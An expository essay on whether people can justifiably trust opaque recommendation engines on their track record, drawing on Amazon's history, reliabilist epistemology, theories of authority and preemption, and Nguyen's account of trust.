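# Trusting an opaque recommendation engine on its track record

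## Recommendation engines, opacity and the case for letting the record decide

A recommendation engine selects, ranks or writes suggestions for readers, using patterns learned from data. Online shops use them to propose products, streaming services to propose films, and social networks to choose which posts appear at the top of a screen. They influence much of what people read and watch. According to Scientific American's *How Recommendation Algorithms Work*, Netflix stated in 2017 that its users discovered around 80 percent of shows through algorithmic recommendations.

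Some recommendation engines perform well for years even though nobody, including their builders, can explain a particular suggestion or predict the next one. Whoever runs such an engine has to decide how much to let it do. An editor can review its suggestions and use the good ones, or the engine can publish alongside human writers without review. The obvious evidence for this decision is the engine's track record, the scored history of its past outputs. Whether a good record is enough by itself is partly a statistical question and partly a question about what justifies a belief, and the answer depends on details of how these engines work.

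### How an engine arrives at a suggestion

Most modern engines work in three steps. First, they cut a huge catalogue down to a list of candidates short enough to examine closely. Next, they predict how the user will respond to each candidate, such as how likely they are to click on it or what rating they would give it. Finally, they rank the candidates by that prediction and show the top few. The code that Twitter, now X, published in March 2023 roughly followed these steps. According to Scientific American, the system collected the best posts from several sources, an AI model evaluated them, and a filter removed posts from blocked accounts and posts the user had already seen.

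In a toy example of the arithmetic, three readers have rated four articles from 1 to 5, but one of them, Ana, has not yet read two of the articles.

| Reader | Taxes | Chess | Volcanoes | Gardens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The engine can show Ana the article on volcanoes or the one on gardens. To predict her ratings, it first measures how alike the readers are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each reader's ratings as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is close to 1 when the arrows point in nearly the same direction. Using the two articles that all three readers have rated, the similarity between Ana and Ben is (4×5 + 1×1) / (√17 × √26), or about 1.00, and between Ana and Cleo it is (4×1 + 1×5) / (√17 × √26), or about 0.43. The predicted rating is the average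 of Ben's and Cleo's ratings, weighted by these similarities. This gives (1.00×5 + 0.43×2) / 1.43, or about 4.1, for volcanoes and about 2.9 for gardens, so the engine shows Ana the article on volcanoes.

This method, called collaborative filtering, predicts one person's preferences from those of others. Amazon compared products with one another instead of comparing customers. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* explains that comparing a visitor with every other customer took too long during a single visit, whereas the company could rebuild its lists of related products daily because only a tiny subset of customers buys any given product. It also reports that the product-based lists gave better recommendations. Most engines today combine collaborative filtering with information about the items, such as genre or author. Many also replace the weighted average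 with a neural network, a model trained by adjusting its numerical settings, called weights, until its predictions fit past behaviour.

Suppose Ana had given the chess article a 5 because her son loved hearing her read it aloud. Her similarity to Ben falls to about 0.77 and her similarity to Cleo rises to about 0.89. The predictions become 3.4 for volcanoes and 3.6 for gardens, which reverses their order even though her opinion of volcanoes has not changed. Customers noticed similar problems early. In August 2000, Techdirt's *Why Amazon Personalization Does Not Always Work* reported that after its writer bought test-preparation books and a dictionary for a friend, Amazon kept offering him more of both, though he had taken the test five years before.

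Anyone can trace the flip to its cause in a table of three rows, but a working engine has millions of rows, most of the cells are empty, and the entries change all day.

### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that people may mean when they call an engine a black box. One is secrecy. Companies treat their engines as trade secrets, and Muenchrath (2024), in *Selling Books with Algorithms*, notes that employees often have to sign confidentiality clauses covering what goes into the engines. Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting users' privacy. For a public contest it opened in 2006, Netflix released about 100 million ratings from some 480,000 users, with the names removed. Two researchers at the University of Texas at Austin later identified some of the users by matching their ratings against a public film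 database. Still, secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to cure, at least in principle, because the company can open its files to the public or to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential.

A recommendation engine can also be opaque because the observer lacks expertise. Most people cannot read program code, so publishing it does not directly help them. They can learn to read it or hire someone who can.

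Neither remedy addresses the last source of opacity, the scale of a learned model. A neural network learns its rule for ranking articles, and that rule is spread over weights that have no individual meaning for an expert to look up. For this reason, Thomas Dimson, who led the design of Instagram's original ranking algorithm, argued that publishing source code adds little transparency. He wrote that reading the models' billions of interacting weights is "like hoping to understand psychology by examining individual brain cells".

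The division is not exact. Muenchrath, drawing on Nick Seaver's work, points out that many people build each large engine, so no single coder has an overview of it. A senior engineer at a music-streaming company told Seaver that what went on inside the engine was "very much black magic", even to people who had written much of it. This is a kind of lack of expertise, but no individual could overcome it by study.

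A recommendation engine is opaque, in the strict sense, when people cannot fully predict or explain its particular outputs even if they can see its code. Only this kind of opacity, which remains after the code is disclosed and experts have studied it, bears on whether to trust the engine on its track record. If secrecy were the only problem, it would be sensible to demand the code before trusting the engine at all.

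Engineers can understand some aspects of an opaque recommendation engine. In 2014 Amazon asked a team to design a new recommendation algorithm for Prime Video, its film service. The team built a neural network that compressed each customer's viewing history through a narrow layer of 100 units and then reconstructed it. If the reconstruction gave a high score to a film the customer had not seen, the system recommended that film. According to Amazon Science, this system did so much worse than a list of the previous two weeks' most popular rentals that the researchers reran the experiments several times in disbelief. They then realized that most people choosing a film want a recent release, and that the network did not account for time. They retrained it on histories sorted by date and scored it on whether a customer watched at least one of its top six suggestions in the two weeks after a cutoff.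 By that measure it beat the older product-based method two to one.

The researchers could explain why the first version did badly and the second did better without explaining any single recommendation. They could also score both versions without looking inside them. Muenchrath defends a similar approach to criticising bookselling algorithms, which judges them by their outputs and effects without examining the code. People who want to use an engine take the same approach when they judge it by its track record.

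### Predictable averages, unpredictable suggestions

A recommendation engine's overall results can be predictable even when the result of each suggestion is not. Suppose that each suggestion has a one in ten chance of earning a click, independent of the others. Nobody can say more about the next suggestion than that a click is unlikely. Over 10,000 suggestions, however, the expected number of clicks is 1,000, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that expectation) is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is 30. The total will then land between 940 and 1,060 about 95 times in 100. Similarly, an insurer can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn this year without knowing which ones.

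The calculation assumes that the one in ten chance stays constant and that failures are independent. A faulty update that spoils every reader's suggestions on the same morning would violate the second assumption. The average also doesn't measure how bad the individual misses are. Nine ignored suggestions out of ten is a fine result for a bookshop unless some of the nine are libellous rather than merely dull.

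A recommendation engine can also perform respectably on average while containing a plain mistake, as Amazon's once did. It treated product B as related to product A if people who bought A were more likely than the average customer to buy B. But people who buy any given product are, on average, heavier shoppers than the typical customer, so they are more likely to buy any other product, related or not.

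Suppose half of a shop's customers are light buyers, with a 1 percent chance of buying any given product, and half are heavy buyers, with a 10 percent chance. The average customer then has a 5.5 percent chance of buying an atlas. But among customers who bought a kettle, heavy buyers outnumber light ones by ten to one, so the chance of buying an atlas is about 9.2 percent, and the measure shows a link between two unrelated products. Amazon had been using the uncorrected measure for six years when its researchers published a description of the method in 2003, and they took several more years to find the flaw and fix it. They did so by discounting the extra purchases that heavy buyers make anyway. Brent Smith, one of those researchers, called the result "a large improvement to recommendations quality".

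The engine had performed well enough, all that time, for the company to keep it running. Such a record supports the claim that an engine does better than the alternatives someone has tried. It does not show that the engine is free of systematic error, and in this case people found the error by getting the mathematics right.

### Reliance, trust and authority

Reliance and trust are different, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of it. An editor with ten minutes to fill a page may paste in the engine's list every morning while thinking it mediocre. She relies on the engine but does not trust it. Trust is an attitude, and it is warranted when a person holds it because the system is reliable at the task and would lose it if the system were not. Someone who trusts an engine because its interface is attractive may turn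 out to be right, but the trust is unwarranted because it would continue even if the engine got worse.

Authority is the degree to which a system's output takes effect without a person first judging it on its merits. It depends on how the system is used, so an engine can have a great deal of authority in an office where nobody trusts it. For an engine that produces text or selections for publication, the main levels of authority are these.

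| Arrangement | What happens to an output that nobody looks at |
|---|---|
| The engine suggests to an editor | Nothing; the editor makes the page herself |
| The engine publishes after approval | It stays unpublished |
| The engine publishes unless someone vetoes | It appears when the time for objections runs out |
| The engine publishes freely | It appears at once, and people can only remove it afterwards |

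The largest step is from requiring an editor's approval to giving her a veto. She may read the same drafts as before, but items she doesn't act on are now published instead of held. On days when she is ill or swamped, the engine in effect publishes freely.

Amazon's purchasing department moved up a similar ladder, with stock orders in place of text. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* describes a team of machine-learning scientists under Ralf Herbrich that tried to forecast orders. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products but failed for those that sold only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million to cover. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what human workers had done. Once the forecasts did well enough in this comparison, Amazon added them to the software its vendor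 managers used, which is the bottom rung of the ladder. Some years later, by June 2018, software was replacing these highly paid managers, who negotiated with major brands, by predicting what shoppers wanted and how much to charge for it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times (2018).

### Amabot and the Amazon editors

Amazon had been through something similar with the writing on its site. It began selling books online in 1995 and at first wanted staff who could write about them. James Marcus joined in 1996 as employee number 55. In his memoir, discussed in The Complete Review, he recalls Jeff Bezos telling him at the interview, "We'd be hiring you for your abilities as a book critic." The editorial department wrote the site's copy and chose which products to feature.

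Around 2000 Amazon tested this department against Amabot, a program that generated recommendations from what a customer had already bought, and the program displaced the people. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Everything Store'*, which retells episodes from Brad Stone's book of that name about the company, reports that most of the editorial writers and editors lost their jobs or moved to other departments. Many of them blamed Amabot. In 2002 somebody, presumably an employee, placed a classified advertisement in a Seattle newspaper addressed to "Dearest Amabot", calling it a "jury-rigged rust bucket" and promising that flesh and blood would prevail. (The Christian Science Monitor names the paper as the Stranger; a photograph caption published by Schappell (2021), in *How Amazon Created a Personalized Store for Every Customer*, has it as Seattle Weekly.)

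The surviving accounts contain more anecdote than data, and The Christian Science Monitor gives no sales figures for either side. It is clearer how Amazon generally settled such contests. It ran A/B tests, which show one version of a page to some visitors and another version to others, then compare what the two groups do. MarketingProfs reported on a talk that two heads of personalisation at Amazon, Matt Round and his successor Ronny Kohavi, gave at conferences in 2004. The vice-presidents in charge of product categories had met every Friday to argue over the top of the home page, in long, loud meetings with little performance data. Amazon replaced the meetings with a queue. Each department formatted its content for a slot and waited its turn, and the system swapped out whatever underperformed. Amazon measured performance by sales, usually by conversion, the share of visitors who buy. Even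 experienced staff had many ideas that did not improve it. Round told Schappell that "data trumps intuition" and that his own intuition had been wrong "time and time again".

For a shop, this was a reasonable way to decide. It took the choice away from whoever argued loudest, and the results could prove anyone wrong. But the tests measured only which version of a page led to more buying during the test. A customer with $30 for one book spends $30 whether she chooses a book she will reread for years or one she abandons on page 40, and the data look the same. Conversion also doesn't measure whether a review was honest or well written, or whether readers came across anything they would not have looked for. A much later audit of book recommendations on Amazon's French site, summarised in Tech Policy Press, found tightly knit clusters of similar books that took a user an average of 24.9 clicks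 on recommendations to escape. A sales test would not detect these clusters, since a reader can buy quite happily inside one.

Better evidence about what the editors contributed comes from an outsider. Edelman (2002), in *The Effect of Editorial Discretion Book Promotion on Sales at Amazon.com*, an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, studied 34 pages on which Amazon's staff listed books of their own choosing. At any given moment these pages were the same for every visitor. Amazon did not publish sales, so Edelman inferred them from each book's displayed sales rank, and he used a program to record which books appeared on which pages and how often. Promotion by the editors raised sales. The increase was greatest for newly released hardcovers, and larger for children's books, books in stock and books that Amazon sold at a lower price than Barnes & Noble. It was also larger between Thanksgiving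 and Christmas than before or after. On average, a listing had about one third of the short-run effect of an appearance in the New York Times Book Review. Over a year, the editors' promotions together affected sales about three fifths as much as the Times's book reviews did.

So the editors were helping to sell books when Amazon cut them back, but it is harder to say how much of the effect came from their judgement. Almost any book would sell better from a prominent spot on a busy site, and Edelman's finding that a listing had more effect on pages with few books than on crowded ones suggests that visibility was partly responsible. He also left the personalised pages out of his analysis, so his thesis doesn't show whether the editors or the program sold more. It does show that the editors' pages required recurring payments to staff, at a time when investors had begun to ask for profits. The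 engine was cheaper, so it would have been the better choice for Amazon even if it had only matched the editors' sales.

Personalisation also gave the engine more autonomy, though it is not obvious that anyone chose this. A person can check 34 pages that every visitor shares, but nobody can check a different page for each of millions of customers before it appears. Once Amazon wanted what Bezos called a store for every customer, its engine had to publish without review or not at all. Even so, the engine never fully replaced human editors, and in 2016 a team was still picking books for Amazon alongside the automated suggestions.

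### The argument from the record

Amazon's managers did not need a theory of justification to act as they did, but their reasoning generalises. Others now apply it to engines that write as well as select. For example, X lets AI writers earn the right to publish on Community Notes, its scheme for adding context to misleading posts, based on their scores. The full reasoning has four premises.

1. Reliability can justify accepting an output without reasons.
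2. Where an engine is more reliable than people, its output should stand.
3. The engine's record shows that it will stay reliable.
4. The score in the record measures what matters.

Therefore people may give the engine authority, although nobody can explain its particular outputs.

Without the first premise, no record could ever be long enough, because opponents of the engine want an explanation and a record does not contain one. The second compares the engine with the editors. An engine that is right nine times in ten has a weak claim against editors who are right 19 times in 20, but a strong one against editors who are right seven times in ten. The second premise also includes a claim about who should give way when the two disagree, which someone could reject while accepting the comparison. The third is needed to extend the argument from past cases to future ones, however many past cases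 there are, because the readers or the catalogue may change, or an update may change the engine. The fourth connects the number in the record to what people wanted in the first place. Amazon could more or less assume that connection because it was a shop that counted sales, but a newspaper that counted clicks could not.

The conclusion leaves open how much authority the engine should have. On the bottom rung, shaky premises don't do much harm, because an editor who sees a bad suggestion passes over it, and a mistaken premise mostly wastes her time. On each higher rung, less human judgement stands between a false premise and the reader. If an engine publishes freely, all four premises must hold on the day of publication, including for kinds of case not yet in its record.

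## Whether reliability without reasons can justify acceptance and deference

Most people accept a thermometer's reading without knowing how the instrument works, and this seems reasonable if the thermometer is accurate. According to the first premise of the argument from the record, people may likewise accept an opaque engine's output if the engine is reliable enough, even though nobody can give the reasons for that output.

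The premise comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give the reasons. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the modern version in 1979. On this view, a child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there because eyesight is reliable at that distance, even though she can't explain how her eyes work. Internalists hold instead that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what justifies it.

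Internalists and reliabilists disagree less about engines than this suggests. An editor who has studied an engine's record has a reason to believe its next output, because its outputs have usually been right, though she lacks a reason drawn from the subject itself, such as a fact about the book or the reader. Many internalists could accept her reason, just as they trust the readings of a thermometer that has always agreed with other thermometers. The dispute matters more for readers, who usually know nothing of the record. A reliabilist would still call their belief justified, as long as the engine is reliable.

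### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations. A simulation runs through more steps than any person could check, so if justification required checking each one, nobody could be justified in believing the result. Under their account, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. A correct result from a lucky run does not justify belief. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, in which one good cup makes the next more likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but not if it is a bad one.

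The theory covers only claims that can be true or false. A recommendation displayed as a book cover is neither, so the belief in question must be something like "this reader will enjoy the book" or, if the engine writes text, "this sentence is accurate". An engine may be reliable about one of these and very unreliable about the other.

Nobody can observe reliability directly. Durán and Formanek therefore list four sources of evidence for it, which carry over to recommendation engines fairly easily.

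| Source of evidence | What people do | Example for a recommendation engine |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program computes what its designers intended, and compare its results with measurements | Compare predicted ratings with the ratings readers later gave |
| Robustness analysis | Build models with different structures and see where they agree | Train a second engine of another design and compare the top suggestions |
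| History of implementations | Consider how the techniques have fared elsewhere | Ask how collaborative filtering has worked in other shops |
| Expert knowledge | Have specialists judge the assumptions and the plausibility of the results | Ask a children's librarian to review what the engine shows to children |

Their example of robustness is a pair of models of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and the other simulated whole local populations. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second showed 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected because it assumed that people mix evenly. The agreement supports a claim about the timing of the peak better than one about the size of the epidemic.

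An engine's track record belongs mainly in the first row of the table, since it compares outputs with outcomes. The third row covers the history of techniques, which includes what happened to other people's systems. So past success is only part of the evidence, even on a theory designed to justify belief without reasons. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require anyone who relies on a method of checking to be able to give reasons for thinking that it works, so a company that cites its engine's scores must be able to defend the scoring. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. It may have to end in something more basic than evidence, such as the trust someone places in her own eyes when she checks the scores against a spreadsheet. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a trust in people, objects and our own senses that comes before any ability to form justified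 beliefs.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and regroups the evidence into three kinds of "reliability indicator": technical performance, the expert knowledge and established theory that go into a system, and a wider community's scrutiny of its outputs. He holds that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs, which is more than a track record because it covers cases that have not yet come up.

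Durán's main example is a notorious 2016 study in which the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used some 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Strictly, this score is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, though Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had originally found a real difference between the groups.

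Durán denies that any of this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with anything criminologists know. A strict reliabilist could answer that the missing theory would not matter if the network really were right about 95 of every 100 new faces. But it is hard to see how one collection of photographs could establish that accuracy. A network can separate two sets of pictures by anything that differs between them, including how people came to be in each set. Knowledge from outside the record matters because it gives people grounds to expect the success to continue.

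Durán contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical papers and data on genes, diseases and drugs. Researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The researchers accepted that this risk limited the drug's use, and further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion. By then, belief in the drug rested on much more than the system's past performance.

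### Treatment before mechanism

Medicine is the best-known precedent for accepting results without reasons. Some early researchers on expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice, held that a system should justify its advice by the principles of its field, including cause and effect. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes this demand and argues that doctors often fail to meet it. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that the treatment helped, and patients would have suffered if doctors had waited for an explanation.

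Relying on a plausible explanation can also do harm. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning of sudden death. When a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. London therefore objects to ranking explanations above accuracy in fields where causes are poorly understood. He would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

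This supports the first premise well, but it does not show that long experience alone justifies trust. Bloodletting had one of the longest records in medicine, and generations of doctors believed they had seen it work. The best evidence for a drug comes from trials that compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, and a record of past successes includes no such comparison. A company can also retrain its engine overnight, whereas a tablet stays the same from year to year.

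Besides, a doctor normally decides whether a patient should take the tablet, so London's examples belong near the bottom of the ladder of authority. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

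### Which process is the reliable one

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but every output comes from many processes at once, some described more broadly than others. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection, known as the generality problem, in 1998. Suppose an engine has written 1,000 short factual notes, of which 950 were accurate. Forty were about medicines, and 26 of those were accurate, including the only two written since its latest update. Its next note is about a medicine. The process "writing notes" is 95 percent reliable, "writing notes about medicines" is 65 percent reliable, and "writing notes about medicines since the update" has been accurate both times. All three descriptions fit the new note, so the theory does not yet settle whether a belief in it is justified.

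Reliabilists have replied that the right description of a process is the one a science of that process would use, which for human beings would be psychology. An engine is easier to specify than a human editor, because its builders can name a particular version, freeze its weights and test it. But this leaves open the range of subjects over which to judge its reliability. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which proposed cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though Durán notes reports that many of the claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

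Another reply is that everyone has this problem. An internalist who believes the next note because 95 percent of past notes were accurate must also explain why she didn't count only the medical ones. That is true, but it doesn't help someone decide what the engine may publish. Statisticians call the choice of which past cases to count the reference class problem. The choice is harmless when every sensible description gives a high figure. When the figures are as far apart as 95 and 65 percent, the cautious course is to let the engine publish on other subjects and keep an editor checking its notes on medicines.

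### Readable models and the right to reasons

Some critics accept that reliability can justify belief but think people should not settle for it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models they can read. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and number of previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. If that result is typical, accuracy is often not a good reason to choose a model people can't read.

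HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Boris Babic and colleagues distinguish interpretable systems, which decide by a function that people can follow, from explainable ones, in which a black box makes the decisions and a second, simpler function approximates it. Explainable systems are a popular compromise, but Rudin criticizes them too, pointing out that the approximation must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the black box. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

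Her case is strongest where the data are a table with a few meaningful columns. Recommendation engines often work from millions of viewing histories or from the text of articles, and a readable alternative may be much worse at these tasks. Amazon's neural network for films, for example, eventually did far better than the simpler product-based method. So her argument does not refute the first premise, but it shifts the burden of proof. A company that wants credit for an opaque engine's record should show that it tried a readable engine on the same task and what it would lose by using the readable one.

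The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people affected by decisions need explanations in order to speak up for themselves. Someone who knows why a bank refused her a loan can change what the bank objected to, or show that it made a mistake. Knowing that the bank's decisions are right 95 percent of the time doesn't help her do either, and if she is among the other 5 percent, she can't show it without knowing the reasons.

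The usual reply is that requiring explanations can reduce accuracy, and that people may prefer the better decision even if it is explained less well. A patient might well choose the more accurate diagnosis. This reply is less convincing when the errors harm someone other than the person who benefits from the accuracy. If an engine publishes a false statement about a restaurant, the owner loses customers, while readers still benefit from the engine's accuracy on average.

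How much the owner is entitled to know depends on what she needs it for. She needs the evidence for the statement, such as a link to the inspection report, and a way to challenge it. She probably has little use for an account of the engine's weights. An engine that writes can supply such evidence even if nobody can explain how it chose the words, and a reader can check the link without trusting the engine. A ranking has no such evidence attached. If a bookshop's engine stops showing a novel, the novel's author can only ask what raises a book in the ranking, and if the engine is opaque, its builders may be unable to tell her.

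### Human experts are opaque too

One possible reply to all these critics is that nobody can observe an editor's reasoning either. People are also poor at explaining their own judgments. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent chose the one on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. An editor's account of why she turned down a manuscript may be no more accurate.

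Expertise, as philosophers usually define it, also does not require an ability to explain. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Goldman's definition, on which an expert has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. One can test that skill by its results, and an engine is in some ways easier to test than a person. Its builders can give it 10,000 old cases, change one detail in each and run them all again, which would be impractical with a human editor.

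An expert's stated reasons are useful even when they did not cause her judgement. A reviewer who complains that the second half of a history contradicts the first gives readers a claim they can check in the book. She also commits herself to a standard, so if she praises a similar muddle next month, people can ask her why. An engine that returns only a score gives readers no reason they can check or compare with its later scores.

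People also have a lifetime's experience of the mistakes other people make. An editor who can summarise a difficult court judgment will hardly ever confuse the defendant with the judge, so success at the hard task is good evidence of success at the easy one. That inference is much weaker for an engine, which may do the hard task well and still fail at the easy one.

The other difference is how errors combine. Suppose ten newspapers each employ an editor who misses one libel in 20. If their lapses were independent, the chance that all ten would miss the same libel would be about one in 10 trillion. If all ten papers used the same engine, with the same error rate, the chance would be one in 20. Real editors share training and prejudices, so their chance falls somewhere between the two. A shared engine and a group of editors can therefore have the same average error rate but carry quite different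 risks.

### When the engine and the editor disagree

The second premise goes further, from accepting a reliable output to letting it overrule people. Joseph Raz gave the classic defence of such deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagined two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, such as who promised what. Her verdict then replaces those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, since otherwise there was no point in going to her. Raz called this preemption. He argued that an authority's directives normally have this force if people would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the directives than by judging for themselves.

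Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account of authority to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If a person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the question out herself, the authority's belief replaces her own reasons rather than adding to them. An engine may have no beliefs, so applying the account to one means substituting its outputs for beliefs. Raz's condition about reasons also carries over, and is demanding. An engine trained to maximise a shop's sales reflects the reader's reasons only where they affect her spending, so it would have no authority over her in Raz's sense, however well it predicted what she would buy.

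Preemption sounds excessive, because an editor's opinion is surely worth something. A small calculation shows why it might be right all the same. Suppose an editor and an engine each judge whether 10,000 items are fit to publish. The editor is right about 80 percent of them and the engine about 90 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 2,600 items. The engine is right about 1,800 of these and the editor about 800, so in a disagreement the engine is right 69 percent of the time. Her dissent does lower the odds that the engine is right, from 90 percent to 69, but she would still do better to give way. (If both were right 80 percent of the time, the figure would be 50 percent and neither would have a reason to defer.)

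| What the editor does | Items judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Follows her own judgement | 8,000 |
| Overrules the engine in a random half of their disagreements | 8,500 |
| Always follows the engine | 9,000 |
| Overrules the engine only when she is certain | 9,080 |

The last row assumes that she is certain about 1,000 of the items and right about 980 of them, while the engine is right about its usual 90 percent. They will disagree about 116 of these items, and she will be right about 98 of those. Complete deference is therefore more accurate than habitual second-guessing but less accurate than selective second-guessing.

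Jennifer Lackey's objection to preemption concerns cases like those 98. If the authority's verdict replaces all of a person's own reasons, that person has no grounds for rejecting an absurd verdict. Thomas Grundmann, who holds the preemptive view, discusses the problem in *Preemptive Authority*, where he quotes Lackey's charge that the view "fails to provide the resources for rationally rejecting an authority's testimony". Suppose an engine with years of good results writes that the mayor died in 1912, but the editor had lunch with the mayor yesterday. On a strict reading of preemption, the editor can't use the lunch as a reason to reject the engine's claim. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey adds that experts may prey on those who defer to them. Similarly, somebody could learn to manipulate an engine, and readers who have set their own reasons aside would be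 easy victims.

One reply is that preemption removes only the editor's reasons about the question, and leaves her reasons about the authority, so she may treat the sentence about the mayor as a sign that the engine has broken down. Lackey's side can answer that she recognises the sentence as absurd only by using what she knows about the mayor, which she was supposed to have set aside. Hexsel defends a narrower thesis, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it does not leave them at the mercy of predators. Others give up replacement altogether. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* proposes that people give their own considerations a proper place among the reasons for and against a view.

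Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. Someone who adds up 30 numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at once that the total is wrong, even if it is off by less than one. Raz left open whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's claim to obedience, but he argued that checking for clear mistakes does not defeat the purpose of having an authority, because nobody has to go through the underlying reasons again.

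This seems the right place to draw the line for an engine. An editor who redoes its work on every item will mostly make things worse, but one who stops the sentence about the mayor loses no accuracy. The second premise therefore fails as a rule for all disagreements, but it holds for ordinary ones if someone has scored the engine and the editors on the same items. The table also assumes that the editor is usually right when she feels certain. If she were right about only 85 percent of those items, overruling the engine would do more harm than good, so her record on them needs to be checked too.

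### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Even an editor who is entitled to overrule the engine may stop noticing when she should. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that one common form of trust is an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. This attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will work with a further disposition to turn away questions about whether to accept it. An experienced climber who trusts her rope can think about the climb, while a novice who hangs from the rope and worries about it is relying on it without trusting it.

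Nguyen does not regard this as a failing, because people have limited attention and could not act if they questioned everything they depend on. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. The attitude is efficient because it removes checks, but this also lets mistakes through. If somebody tampered with the list, he would come home with the wrong groceries. The danger is greater with complex technology, because a company can change how its search engine works without telling the people who trust it. He calls people gullible about technology if they let new devices and services into their thinking too readily.

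His account poses a problem for the idea of warranted trust, which is supposed to lapse if the system becomes unreliable. Someone with an unquestioning attitude resists the evidence that would make it lapse. The better an engine's record, the more natural it is to stop checking, and the longer a decline could go unnoticed.

People can question a source in general while accepting its particular outputs. In Nguyen's own example, a memory researcher studies how memory fails and accepts that hers is fallible, yet she doesn't question her recollection of what she had for breakfast. With an engine, people can also divide the work, so that readers accept each suggestion without question while somebody else keeps testing whether the engine still deserves their trust. That trust is then warranted only as long as the tester keeps testing and has the power to intervene.

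### An adviser that is never wrong

All these difficulties come from the possibility of error, but deference might do harm even if the adviser had a perfect record. In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander, posting as Scott (2012), describes the Whispering Earring, a piece of jewellery that advises whoever wears it. Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it serves the wearer's own happiness. A book records the lives of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the advice. At first the earring speaks only about major decisions, but later it advises on breakfast, and eventually it directs single muscles in a language of hisses and clicks that the wearer obeys by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large families. When they die, the priests preparing their bodies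 find that the parts of the brain used for thinking have wasted away.

The earring's first advice to everyone is to take it off. Since it is never wrong, a person who deferred to it completely would take it off at once, so the book contains only people who ignored that advice. Their satisfaction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because regret requires reflection and the wearers were losing the capacity for it. When an adviser changes the people who judge it, those changes can account for part of its perfect record.

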